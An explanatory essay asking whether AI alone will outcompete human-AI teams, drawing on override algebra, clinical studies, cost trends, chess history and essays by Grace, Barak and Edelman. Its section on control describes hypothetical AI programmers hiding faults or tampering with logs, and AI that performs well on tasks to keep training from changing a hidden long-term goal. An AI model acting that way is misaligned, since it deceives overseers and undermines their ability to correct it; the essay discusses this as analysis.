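# Will AI systems outcompete human-AI teams in general, or only in narrow domains?

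## How people, AI and human-AI teams are compared

A human-AI team, also called a centaur, is one or more people and an AI system producing a result together, such as a radiologist reading a scan next to a program's suggested diagnosis or a programmer working with a coding assistant. One option outcompetes another when it is better on quality, speed or cost by enough that users stop choosing the alternative. A person working with AI usually beats a person working without it, but this doesn't show that teams will remain competitive as AI improves, because the AI system might do better still by itself. Some forecasters expect AI alone to outcompete human-AI teams almost everywhere, while others expect this only in narrow domains such as chess.

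A human-AI team should be compared with both the person alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They define augmentation as the team doing better than the person alone, and synergy as the team doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Augmentation is the measure that matters where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Elsewhere, they point out, most people who praise human-AI combinations have synergy in mind, since without it one would just use the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

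MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* describes two tasks from this work that show the difference between augmentation and synergy. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. This is augmentation without synergy, because the team was more accurate than people alone but less accurate than the AI alone. When identifying birds from photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the team 90%, which is synergy because the team was more accurate than either alone.

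Both results come from the same experimental design. Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 online workers, about 25 for each version of each task, and gave everyone 30 items to label. The "AI" was a mock-up set to get 22 of the 30 items right, although the researchers told participants it was 90% accurate. Seven of its eight mistakes were among ten items of two difficult kinds. One group worked without AI, and another saw the AI's answers. A third also saw a note on each difficult item giving the AI's accuracy on items of that kind. The team scores of 69% and 90% come from this third group. Without the notes, there was no synergy on the birds either, and people who saw only the AI's answers were worse at telling two similar woodpeckers apart than people without AI. The exact percentages are rough because each group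 had only about 25 people, but the same mock AI, at the same accuracy, produced a losing team on one task and a winning team on the other.

Most experiments cannot reveal which kind of team they have. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, a successor to the earlier review that covers generative AI, collected 1,955 measured effects of working with AI, and only 171 of them came with a score for the AI alone. The rest can show augmentation and nothing more. (On average, teams beat the person but fell short of the better of person and AI.)

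### When a team beats its AI

A little algebra shows why a helpful person can become a harmful one without changing at all. Suppose the AI answers first and a person may replace its answer with another, which is an override. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right, *c* the share of its errors that the person repairs, and *s* the share of its correct answers that the person spoils. The team is right when the AI was right and the person left the answer standing, or when the AI was wrong and the person repaired it:

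team accuracy = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The team beats the AI when this exceeds *a*, which simplifies to (1 − *a*)*c* > *as*, or

*a* < *c*/(*c* + *s*).

In a hypothetical example, a person corrects 40% of an AI's errors and spoils 10% of its correct answers. If the AI gets 70 of 100 answers right, the person corrects 12 of the 30 errors and spoils 7 of the 70 correct answers, so the team scores 75%. If the AI gets 95 right, the person corrects 2 of the 5 errors and spoils an average of 9.5 of the 95 correct answers, so the team scores 87.5%, 7.5 points below the AI alone. The team outperforms the AI only when the AI's accuracy is below 80%, which is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1).

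The standard a person must meet to help an AI rises steeply as the AI's accuracy approaches 100%. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the person must correct its wrong answers at more than 4 times the rate at which they spoil its right ones. The ratio must exceed 19 if the AI is right 95% of the time, and 99 if it is right 99% of the time. Someone who corrects 40% of the mistakes of a 95% accurate AI therefore helps only if they spoil less than about 2% of its right answers.

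Clinicians in actual studies land on both sides of the line. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, went back over seven diagnostic studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, then saw the AI's, then settled on a final answer. They call their version of the override condition Human Correction: when the clinician's view prevails over the AI's, the AI must be wrong more often than it is right. Provided that clinicians never abandon an answer they share with the AI, this is the inequality (1 − *a*)*c* > *as* in other words. The counts for three of the studies yield these rates:

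| Study | Errors repaired (*c*) | Correct answers spoiled (*s*) | Crossover | Clinician alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Small-bowel endoscopy | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

All three teams beat the clinician alone, but only the colorectal team beat the AI. The radiologists reading knee scans corrected two thirds of the AI's errors, a larger share than either group of endoscopists. They still scored below the AI because they wrongly overrode a fifth of its correct answers. The small-bowel group closely matched the illustrative person above, and with an AI just past the crossover, the team scored half a percentage point below the AI. The knee and small-bowel studies used simulated AI, so the rows are better evidence of how people override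 AI than of how good diagnostic AI has become.

A person's *c* and *s* can vary with the circumstances. The notes in the bird experiment changed how people treated the AI's answers without changing what they knew about woodpeckers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are less accurate than the AI are also worse at judging when to trust it, which would explain the hotel review results. Improvement in the AI could also change both rates. The errors that remain may be ones that people also find hard, which lowers *c*, while growing trust makes people override the AI less, which lowers both. Forecasting how teams will perform therefore requires estimating these rates as well as extrapolating the AI's accuracy.

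### What human involvement costs

A team can always match the AI's score by having the person accept every answer, which makes *c* and *s* both zero. So where AI alone is the better option, the reason must be the person's bad overrides, the delay they add or their wages.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, put the point about accuracy in mathematical form. A person who weighs every piece of evidence correctly can't do worse with more evidence, so such a person working with an AI never does worse than the AI alone. The person can add a great deal even when neither of them is much use alone. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients, with independent errors. A flag from one of them raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, while flags from both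 raise it to 83%.

A human-AI team can do worse than AI alone when the person treats overlapping evidence as independent. Amin and colleagues model this mistake, which is called correlation neglect. For example, a doctor who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation, although the AI worked from the same X-ray, counts the X-ray twice. Past a certain level of AI capability, the double counting does more harm than the doctor's own information does good, and AI alone does better. That level depends on the overlap, meaning the share of the AI's information that the person already has. In the case the researchers plot, with an overlap of 45%, the AI's information has to be about 1.5 times as precise as the person's before the AI does better alone (precision is the inverse of the variance of the error). With an overlap of 67%, it has to be 1.1 times as precise, and above 75% the AI merely has to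 be better than the person. The researchers conclude that automation eventually wins on these assumptions, but one of them is that people never get better at using AI, which may well be false.

Delay is a disadvantage even when every override is correct. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of high-frequency trading. If a human check takes up half the time of a trading decision, no improvement to the algorithm can make the process more than twice as fast. The essay also describes overseers who lose their skills until they are "correcting less than they screw up", at which point the override condition fails.

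Wages are easier to count, but few accuracy studies count them. Cabrera and colleagues paid $2 for 30 labels, or about seven cents a label, whether or not the worker changed the AI's answer. They also recorded how long each label took, but the times were too erratic to use, probably because online workers take breaks mid-task. Vaccaro and colleagues urge experimenters to report completion time and financial cost along with accuracy. Most published comparisons still cover only quality, so they may miss cases where an AI matches a team on quality but already outcompetes it on price.

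Average accuracy can also understate a person's value to the team. In radiology or bail decisions, a rare error may do so much harm that a person who prevents a few is worth including, even if the team's average accuracy falls. With the 95% accurate AI, the illustrative person above corrects 2 answers in every 100 but makes 9.5 correct ones wrong, so the corrected errors would have to be nearly five times as harmful as the new ones to justify including the person. That is easy to imagine in a cancer ward, but not in sorting hotel reviews.

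### What counts as "alone"

Somebody asks for nearly everything an AI system produces, so "alone" cannot mean that no human is involved at all. Four degrees of involvement matter:

- Setting the goal: a person says what result is wanted and within what limits.
- Steering: a person redirects the work while it is going on, for instance by choosing the next step or dropping an unpromising one.
- Checking: a person examines the result and can send it back or hold it back.
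- Deciding: a person makes the final choice and treats the AI's output as advice.

"AI alone" means that an AI system receives a goal and produces the result with no further human steering, checking or decisions. It still counts as AI alone if a researcher grades the answers afterwards, because the grade cannot change the result.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, similarly sort systems by whether the user acts as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In their running example, a user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. An operator plans and runs the inquiry while the AI suggests search terms and summarises reports. A collaborator edits the AI's plan and keeps part of the work, such as the data analysis. A consultant comments on the plan and the draft but cannot take over. The first four roles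 make the user part of a human-AI team, and only the observer's role is compatible with AI alone.

Feng and colleagues keep the model, the tools and the request the same throughout the example to show that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. The amount of human oversight an AI gets therefore does not show how capable it is. A hospital may require a doctor's signature even when the AI doesn't need the doctor, and a company may let a poor AI run unattended. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) makes the same distinction for research. A system confined to a question that people chose may make an important discovery, while a fully autonomous one may produce trivial or incorrect work.

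The label "autonomous" is applied to human-AI teams most often in scientific work. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) separates control of the workflow, execution of the tasks and authority to validate the result, and it classes several well-known research agents as systems in which AI executes and people verify. By the definition above, these are human-AI teams, even if the people typed very little. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, reserves its top level of autonomy for systems that also choose their own research objectives. The standard for AI alone is less demanding, since a person may still set the goal. *ZGCM-1* also rates how autonomously AI worked on different parts of the model's own research and development, and the ratings differed so much between tasks that a single overall rating would have meant little.

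Experiments on human-AI teams have mostly tested one degree of human involvement. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. We can therefore learn much less from them about teams in which a person sets a direction and then checks the outcome, which is how people work with an AI that carries out long tasks.

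### Tools and agents, narrow and general domains

A tool does a step when a person asks for it, while an agent plans and carries out many steps towards a goal. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who used Google Maps to explain the distinction. Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would compute the route and then drive. A tool therefore always leaves a person with something to do, but an agent may not. The essay also argues that an agent can do anything a tool can by reporting its answer without acting, so with enough data to learn when acting helps, it should never do worse. This is the copying argument for teams applied to agents, and it has the same weakness, because the option not to act helps only a system that knows when to use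 it.

A narrow domain is a bounded kind of task with fixed rules or a clear measure of success, such as chess or predicting protein structures. A general domain is a field made up of many different tasks, such as medicine, research or running a company. A narrow system can be a tool or an agent. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is a narrow tool because scientists choose the proteins and decide what to do with the predictions. Adam, a robot scientist that King and colleagues built to study yeast genes, was just as narrow but worked as an agent. It formed hypotheses, chose experiments, ran them with laboratory robots and revised its hypotheses based on the results.

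One good test can be enough to show whether AI alone beats the team in a narrow domain, but in a general domain the answer depends on how the tasks combine into a whole job. An AI that does nine out of ten tasks better than a person can still do worse on the whole job than a team in which a person does the tenth, as long as the person adds more than is lost by handing the work back and forth.

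## The view that AI alone will win only in narrow domains

Some forecasters expect AI alone to win only in narrow domains such as chess and arithmetic, while human-AI teams stay competitive in most broad fields. The two fullest statements of this view appeared in 2022, in the months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so we can now compare their predictions with what has happened since.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts wrote one, and the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman wrote the other. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, looked for gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argued that an AI system with long-term plans of its own would have no decisive advantage over people with AI tools. Neither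 essay is mainly about jobs or markets, but both rely on much the same argument about competition:

1. People with AI tools do better than people without them in many broad fields.
2. Whenever AI gains an ability, people can have that ability as a tool.
3. An AI agent therefore competes with people who have current tools, and not with unaided people.
4. The agent's advantage over people with current tools may stay small outside narrow domains.

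Arithmetic is an example of a narrow domain where machines alone have won. Barak and Edelman recall that until the 1960s, NASA employed people called computers to do the calculations for its space missions. A ten-dollar calculator can now do calculations that no person can. Machines took over the arithmetic completely, but people kept running the missions and had better calculations to work with.

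In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people did better on average with AI tools than without them. Whether people get every new AI ability as a tool depends on what developers can build and choose to sell. If they do, AI agents will compete with people who have those tools, but the agents' advantage could still be large. People can match an agent by copying its decisions, but when they try to improve on those decisions, they risk overriding good ones. The size of the gap has to be measured, probably field by field.

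### What an agent gains over a person with tools

Grace calls human-level ability a moving target. An AI agent that makes art would have worked much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022, who had image generators. She argues that if people keep getting AI abilities as tools, agents may never gain an overwhelming advantage at important tasks.

One reason to expect abilities to spread is that people get most of their power from shared knowledge and technology, and little from individual intelligence. In Grace's example, a Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American can order drinks from across the ocean. The owners of an AI somewhat smarter than any person would probably sell its work, which would add to what everyone else can use. Grace mentions a possible exception in a footnote. If several mathematicians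 can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve a 10, the first AI to solve a 10 has outdone all of humanity, even though it is only slightly better than the best individual.

She lists three advantages that an agent would keep over a person with a tool:

- An equivalent tool may not exist, for instance if training a system to that level of ability always produces an agent.
- An agent knows the final goal and can fit every step to it, while a tool handles only its own part of the problem.
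- Using an ability of one's own mind is smoother than using a tool. People who multiply quickly in their heads do it more often than people who have to get out a calculator.

Grace is unsure whether the missing tool or the knowledge of the goal matters much. She thinks the smoother interface matters mostly for brief, unimportant tasks. For example, mental arithmetic may help someone buy cheaper groceries, but anyone facing a large financial decision has time to find a calculator. This argument is convincing for a decision that needs one calculation, but less so for a large project made up of small steps. If consulting a tool takes one minute at each of 2,000 steps, it adds about 33 hours to the project.

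Grace also sketched a future in which most customers want systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn a request into text or an image, and few want agents. She meant this to illustrate how things might look if her doubts were right, not to predict it, and it now looks dated because developers sell general-purpose agents that carry out long tasks. People can use these agents too, so new abilities have reached people roughly as they must for the argument to hold. But the tool is now often an agent, and the person supervising it may do little besides set the goal and check the result.

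Chess is the best-known counterexample. For years, human players using the strongest engines beat engines playing alone, but eventually the human made the team play worse. A team can still match the engine if the player accepts every move it suggests, but then there is no reason to include the player.

Grace says she is arguing only that the gap between AI systems and people may be smaller than people assume, not that people might be better. She allows that agents with a mild advantage might still outcompete people, "just more slowly". Her argument therefore supports the narrow-domains view only if users have some other reason to prefer human-AI teams.

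Two copies of one AI system tend to make the same mistakes, and a person who is less accurate overall may still catch some of them, as the colorectal endoscopists did. So even if AI is superior to a human, it does not follow that two AI systems must be superior to a human and an AI, as a reader argued in a reply to Grace. But AI can take over at least part of the checking, and the person then has to add something that extra copies of the AI do not. In a later comment, Barak himself describes checking an AI's behaviour with several copies of an AI monitor, each with a somewhat different prompt.

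### Headroom

AI can far surpass people at a task only if the task has headroom, Grace's term for room to do much better than people with tools already do. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, but she finds little in three kinds of task. In the first, people already come close to the best possible performance. For example, no machine can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe. In the second, people already get most of the possible value, as with a fork, which is perhaps 95% as good as a fork can be. The third kind quickly becomes intractable for anyone. Weather is chaotic, so tiny differences in today's conditions grow into large differences later, and AI probably can't forecast it much further ahead than people can.

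She expects more headroom where people use inefficient methods. People can keep only a few digits in their heads, so one could have predicted that machines would calculate much faster. There is also headroom where thinking time limits the speed of valuable work, and where theory suggests that the best possible performance is far above any yet seen, which may be true of chess.

Competition is harder to classify. A slightly better advertiser or trader can keep winning customers from rivals, so extra skill always helps, but if everyone improves together, nobody ends up better off. Grace concludes that AI could beat people in such contests without gaining more from them than people ever did. Beating people would still be enough to determine who does the work. Another of her readers pointed out that an AI only slightly better at business could outcompete most people almost at once.

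AI alone can also replace teams on tasks with low headroom, where people with tools already perform near the ceiling. It cannot do much better than they do, which limits how much the world gains from automating these tasks, but it can do equally well. The choice then depends on speed and cost, and including a person makes the work slower and more expensive.

### The cost of distrust

Grace's other reason for users to prefer teams is trust. She argues that AI agents have a serious disadvantage as employees because nobody understands them well enough to know what they value or how they will behave in a given case. An agent whose aims differ slightly from the user's does the job less well. Even an agent with exactly the right aims is less useful if the user cannot verify them, because the user must allow for the chance that something is wrong.

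A simple inequality combines this with the costs of human involvement. Let *g* be the extra value of the agent's result compared with the team's, *w* the wages and delay that the agent saves, and *r* the expected cost of relying on an agent that nobody fully trusts. Users choose the agent when

*g* + *w* > *r*.

Suppose an agent's result is worth $20 more than a team's, and using the agent alone saves $80 in wages. The company should keep the person only if it expects distrust to cost more than $100 per job. Most of the gain from dropping the person comes from wages, so a small *g* does not by itself show that the company should keep them.

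The penalty for distrust, *r*, depends heavily on the task. When a program can easily test the result, the user does not need to know the agent's values, and *r* is close to zero. It may be large in a hospital or a boardroom, and the law may increase it. If Grace is right about trust, teams should last longest where errors are harmful and hard to detect, even if AI would do the work slightly better. This prediction is testable and more specific than the claim that AI will win only in narrow domains.

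She also expects demand for systems that keep to a predictable role, because employers often prefer people who follow rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Such demand gives developers a reason to limit what agents may do, but less reason to keep a person involved, since a rule-following system can also run unattended.

### Goals that take years to judge

Barak and Edelman draw the line between AI and people differently, by a decision's horizon, which is the time between making the decision and being able to judge it. Software developers, architects and artists have short-term goals in this sense, because each produces something that others can evaluate on its own merits. Leaders of companies and countries have long-term goals, because nobody can assess a strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out.

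A domain can be broad even if its horizon is short. Barak and Edelman expected AI to surpass 2022 human performance in software engineering, hacking, marketing, visual design and at least parts of science. They write that an AI engineer "may well dominate a human engineer", or at least one without AI tools. They also count systems that drive cars or execute trades as short-term AI, so a person with short-term AI may be directing agents. They therefore concede much more to AI than the chess example suggests.

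Barak and Edelman ask readers to imagine two competing firms. One has a human CEO with AI engineers and advisors, and the other consists entirely of AI. The first firm is a human-AI team even if its AI engineers do all the engineering alone. Both firms have equally good engineers, so the result depends on how much better an AI is than a person at choosing the strategy. Barak and Edelman think the difference would be small, if there is one.

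Barak and Edelman then compare two ways for a company to use AI in such decisions. An AI advisor simulates the effects of a decision and gives reasons for its suggestion that people can check, for example that selling a product at a loss will gain market share. An AI CEO follows a strategy that has no short explanation and works only if the company sticks to it for years. Barak and Edelman compare this to a chess engine sacrificing its queen when the only justification is an enormous tree of moves and replies. They doubt that such strategies work outside games or that a sensible board would trust one blindly.

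Proponents of this view also expect AI advisors to be enough to keep human-AI teams competitive because verifying a solution is usually easier than finding it. Discovering quantum mechanics took thousands of years of accumulated science, but undergraduates now learn it with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks. A human CEO may likewise be able to follow an argument that only an AI could have found. This works as long as the best strategies have explanations that a person can follow, which is an empirical question.

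The forecast that AI would become powerful first at work that others can evaluate quickly has held up well. In early 2026, Barak wrote that capabilities were still improving exponentially, most visibly in a graph by the evaluation group METR. The graph shows the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Task length is different from the horizon of a decision. A program that takes a week to write may take a minute to test, so rapid progress on long software tasks is weak evidence of progress on strategies that take ten years to judge.

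### Chaos and the value of a clever CEO

Barak and Edelman doubt the AI CEO mainly because they think the world is too unpredictable for very elaborate plans to be worthwhile. Weather forecasters with powerful computers easily beat simple rules over a few days, but their advantage shrinks over longer periods until the best available forecast is close to the average for the season. Economic forecasting seems to follow the same pattern. If company strategy does too, extra intelligence stops improving plans beyond some time horizon. Barak and Edelman also cite Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting and advises concentrating on questions of middling difficulty, because simple rules of thumb answer the easy ones and nobody can answer the hardest.

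Critics replied that weather keeps returning to the same range of conditions, while economies accumulate wealth and technology, and that a plan to acquire more of either can bring gains over decades. Barak answered that one can separate a steady trend from the noise around it, and that simple rules predict the trend about as well as complex ones do.

But an AI CEO would not need to predict the distant future to win. Suppose that its decisions, each judged within a month, make its firm grow 1% faster per month than a rival that started at the same size. After ten years the firm would be 3.3 times as large as the rival, without anyone having forecast more than a month ahead. Chaos limits the value of long plans, but it does not prevent many small advantages from adding up. The thought experiment was meant to settle whether an AI would have such an advantage over a person with AI advisors, but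 it cannot do so without evidence from real businesses.

Barak and Edelman do offer some data from Sweden, which tested the cognitive ability of men entering its army. Dal Bó and colleagues matched the scores to the men's later occupations. For each occupation, the table shows how many standard deviations above the mean the average man scored and what he earned.

| Occupation | Score above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
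|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| CEOs, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| CEOs, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| CEOs, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would score in the top 0.1% on cognitive tests, about three standard deviations above the mean. But CEOs of large firms scored lower on average than doctors, even though they earned three times as much. Companies that pay this well would presumably hire cleverer CEOs if cleverness mattered that much.

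This is the weakest part of the essay, and Edelman agreed in the discussion that it might be. In the table, CEOs of larger firms score higher, as one would expect if ability helped. The average could also be modest even if ability matters a good deal. Suppose that success as a CEO depends equally on 12 unrelated traits, including cognitive ability, and that companies hire people three standard deviations above the mean on the total. The average CEO would then be only 3/√12, or about 0.87, standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, very close to the figure for large Swedish firms. On the same assumptions, an AI that was average in the other 11 traits but 12 standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability would beat those CEOs on the total. The model is artificial, but it shows why one cannot infer from human CEOs' scores how valuable abilities far beyond the human range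 would be.

Edelman had a better reply, which does not depend on the Swedish data. Even if more intelligence makes a better CEO, a human CEO might get the same benefit from AI advisors. This again depends on whether people can use AI advice without making it worse. And if chaos does make human and AI strategists equally good, cost would again favor the AI, because the CEO of a large Swedish firm costs nearly two million kronor a year. The human CEO's position would then depend on boards, courts and customers preferring a person.

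Barak and Edelman also doubted that AI would be much better than people at persuasion. They write that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows that being cleverer helps only so much. Critics answered that a person is much better than another dog at getting the bone, and that some people are far more persuasive than others. Later experiments with AI have produced evidence against Barak and Edelman's view.

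### From competition to control

Both essays address the fear that AI systems will pursue their own goals and overpower humanity. The comparison with human-AI teams matters here because people would defend themselves with AI tools. If agents are only slightly better than people with tools, companies and governments have less reason to hand power to agents. Grace argues that any loss of control would then be slower and easier to prevent, for instance by subsidising human involvement. She still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she sees no reason to find it overwhelmingly likely.

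Barak and Edelman assume for the sake of argument that someone will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. But they deny that there are several key domains where only such systems will be powerful. If systems with short-term goals are about as useful, people can rely on them and use them to guard against those with long-term goals.

However, even if people continued to own AI systems and set their goals, AI alone could outcompete human-AI teams in almost every occupation. Evidence that AI will not seize power is therefore not evidence that people will keep their jobs.

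The defence that Barak and Edelman describe also requires powerful tools without long-term goals, and such tools may not exist. They suggested extracting short-term components from long-term systems. As an example, they pointed out that ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, had improved the conventional engine Stockfish. A critic found the example unconvincing and saw no general way to extract such components. Edelman agreed that it would probably be extremely hard.

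Their more promising suggestion was to train AI on short tasks from the start, which they expected developers to do anyway. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives a reward for good results. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, the system reaches the reward in about 60% of attempts when a task has 10 steps, but in only 0.6% when it has 100. Unlike a chess program, a company can't return to an earlier position and try again. Barak and Edelman noted in 2022 that reinforcement learning had had little success outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since applied it widely to language models, especially on mathematics and programming problems, which go well beyond games but still have results that a computer can judge quickly.

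Barak and Edelman argued that there is no reason for a system trained on short tasks to acquire long-term goals unless they help with those tasks. For example, GPT-3, an early language model, was trained to predict the next word of human text. Once a text has repeated the word "blah" ten times, the next word is easy to predict, so a model pursuing the highest total score might start repeating it. GPT-3 did not do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

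Critics described two ways in which training on short tasks could still produce long-term goals. First, a company might reward an AI programmer for how well its code seems to work in the first hour, and the AI may learn to hide faults or tamper with the logs. When the company discovers this weeks later, it trains the AI not to do it again. The AI may learn to stop tampering, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that someone will eventually discover, which would require caring about events long after the task is over. Second, an AI might happen to acquire a long-term goal during training. It would then have a reason to perform well on every short task, to keep further training from changing that goal.

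Edelman replied that this would have to happen almost every time to refute their argument, because otherwise people could choose the systems without such goals. The critic agreed that occasional failures would be much less serious, but doubted that people could reliably tell the two kinds of system apart. Barak has since said that it would count against his view if models behaved in ways that only persistent goals could explain, and had the same goals whether doing a task or monitoring another model. If people used such models as advisors and monitors, the models would pursue their own goals, and adding them to the team would no longer narrow the gap.

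## The view that human-AI teams are a passing stage, and the chess record

Other forecasters agree that people with AI tools are ahead in many fields today, but expect AI alone to overtake them in broad fields too, as it did in chess. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in February 2026 that software engineering was in a "centaur phase", in which programmers and AI together do better than either alone, and that this phase might be very brief. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, which summarises a Business Insider report, Amodei expects software to follow the same course as chess. Fifteen to twenty years earlier, a person checking a chess program's moves could beat any person or program playing alone, but programs now play better without the person.

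Amodei was talking to Ross Douthat of The New York Times. Douthat's introduction, quoted in New Savanna's *Claude's constitution and other matters AI* (2026), calls Amodei "something of a utopian" about AI's benefits who also sees grave dangers. Amodei sells the technology, so his forecast needs support from other sources. Many of Slashdot's readers were sceptical, and one who used Anthropic's models every day reported correcting them every five minutes. But one would expect frequent corrections during a centaur phase, and they don't show how long it will last.

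The argument that human-AI teams are a short phase has three parts: AI improves while the people checking it stay much the same, checking takes time, and AI gets cheaper while wages don't fall.

### Better and faster AI

Under the override condition, a person who repairs 40% of an AI's errors and spoils 10% of its correct answers stops helping when the AI's error rate falls below 20%. If the error rate starts at 50% and halves every year, it reaches 20% after about 16 months. A person who repairs 80% of the errors and still spoils 10% of the correct answers helps until the error rate reaches 11%, which takes 26 months. Doubling the share of errors the person repairs therefore extends the period in which the person helps by only ten months.

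The yearly halving is only an illustration, and the last errors in a field may take much longer to eliminate than the first. But the example shows why training people to check AI better may not extend the centaur phase by much.

Human checking also puts teams at a disadvantage because it adds delay. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that agents will displace tools because users want advice only as a means to results. Even excellent advice on which stock to buy for the next few microseconds is useless to an investor who has to read it first. A company may therefore replace its human checkers with an AI that is worse in many respects but much faster or cheaper.

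People can also lose control without anyone deciding that they are no longer needed. Branwen describes how the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and sees signs that operational pressure was reducing the pilots' oversight to rubber-stamping. High-frequency trading firms cannot involve many people in each decision. Branwen thinks this helps explain the losses at the trading firm Knight Capital, since people may not be able to find a fault and intervene in time.

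Branwen accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. This pressure comes from competition, so it should be strongest where slow competitors lose quickly, as in trading and war. A hospital with no competitor nearby can keep a slow process for decades.

### Falling prices and the ten-minute review

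AI is getting cheaper quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. For example, a score of 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

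An example shows how this could make human review uneconomic. Suppose an AI does a job for $10 and makes a serious mistake in 10% of jobs, and each mistake costs $500 unless someone catches it. A reviewer who earns $60 an hour spends ten minutes on each job and catches half of the mistakes, so the review costs $10 and saves $25 on average. The company could also pay $10 for the AI to check its own work, which would catch a third of the remaining mistakes. After a human review, that check would save only $8.33 on average, less than it costs.

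A year later, after a 13-fold fall in price, an AI check costs 77 cents. The company can now run several checks before a person looks at the work:

| AI checks | Mistakes remaining | Savings from a human review | Cost of AI checks now | Cost a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $25.00 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | 6.7% | $16.67 | $10 | $0.77 |
| 2 | 4.4% | $11.11 | $20 | $1.54 |
| 3 | 3.0% | $7.41 | $30 | $2.31 |

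After three AI checks, the $10 review costs more than it saves, although neither the AI nor the reviewer has changed in quality. The result doesn't depend on the exact fall in price. If the price fell only fivefold, three checks would cost $6, and each would still be worth running.

This depends on each check catching a third of the remaining mistakes. But copies of one AI share many mistakes, so some may survive any number of checks. If these occur in more than 4% of jobs and the human reviewer catches half of them, the review pays for itself however cheap AI becomes. If each mistake costs $50,000, that threshold falls to 0.04%. Falling AI prices should therefore displace people from routine work long before they displace people from work where a mistake is very expensive.

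Businesses may not see the full 13-fold fall. Roodman and Bye found a slower decline on games, of 7- to 10-fold per year, and the price of any given level of performance fell more slowly over time. They warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. One reader pointed out that the price of finished work includes failed attempts, checks and a person's approval, and probably falls much more slowly. Another suspected that AI companies' losses are subsidising their customers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a smaller fall of 5- to 10-fold per year for a fixed level of performance, and found that running the newest models was becoming 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. The savings are therefore largest on tasks that last year's models could already do.

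### Advanced Chess and the freestyle tournaments

Chess is the field where people have watched a centaur phase from beginning to end, or nearly so. Computers overtook most players long before they beat the best one. In *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, a review of the former world champion's book, Collins reports Kasparov's estimate that machines were better than all but the top 5% of people in 1977. Kasparov could still beat 32 computers at once in 1985, but he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997.

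The following year, Kasparov tried playing with a computer instead of against one. In a match in León, Spain, he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each had a PC running a chess program of their choice, a format called Advanced Chess. Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, an essay for The New York Review of Books, that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. With computers, they drew 3–3. The programs caught both players' tactical blunders, which removed Kasparov's advantage in calculation. ChessBase's *The Sunday treat* also credits Topalov's efficient use of the program Fritz in defence.

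The León match showed that a tool can narrow the gap between two people, but not whether a person with a program was better than the program alone, because no program played alone. *Chess of the Future -or- Chess of the Past?* (Chess for All Ages, 2010) lists later events in León until 2002 and in Maastricht from 2004 to 2006, which were also contests between people.

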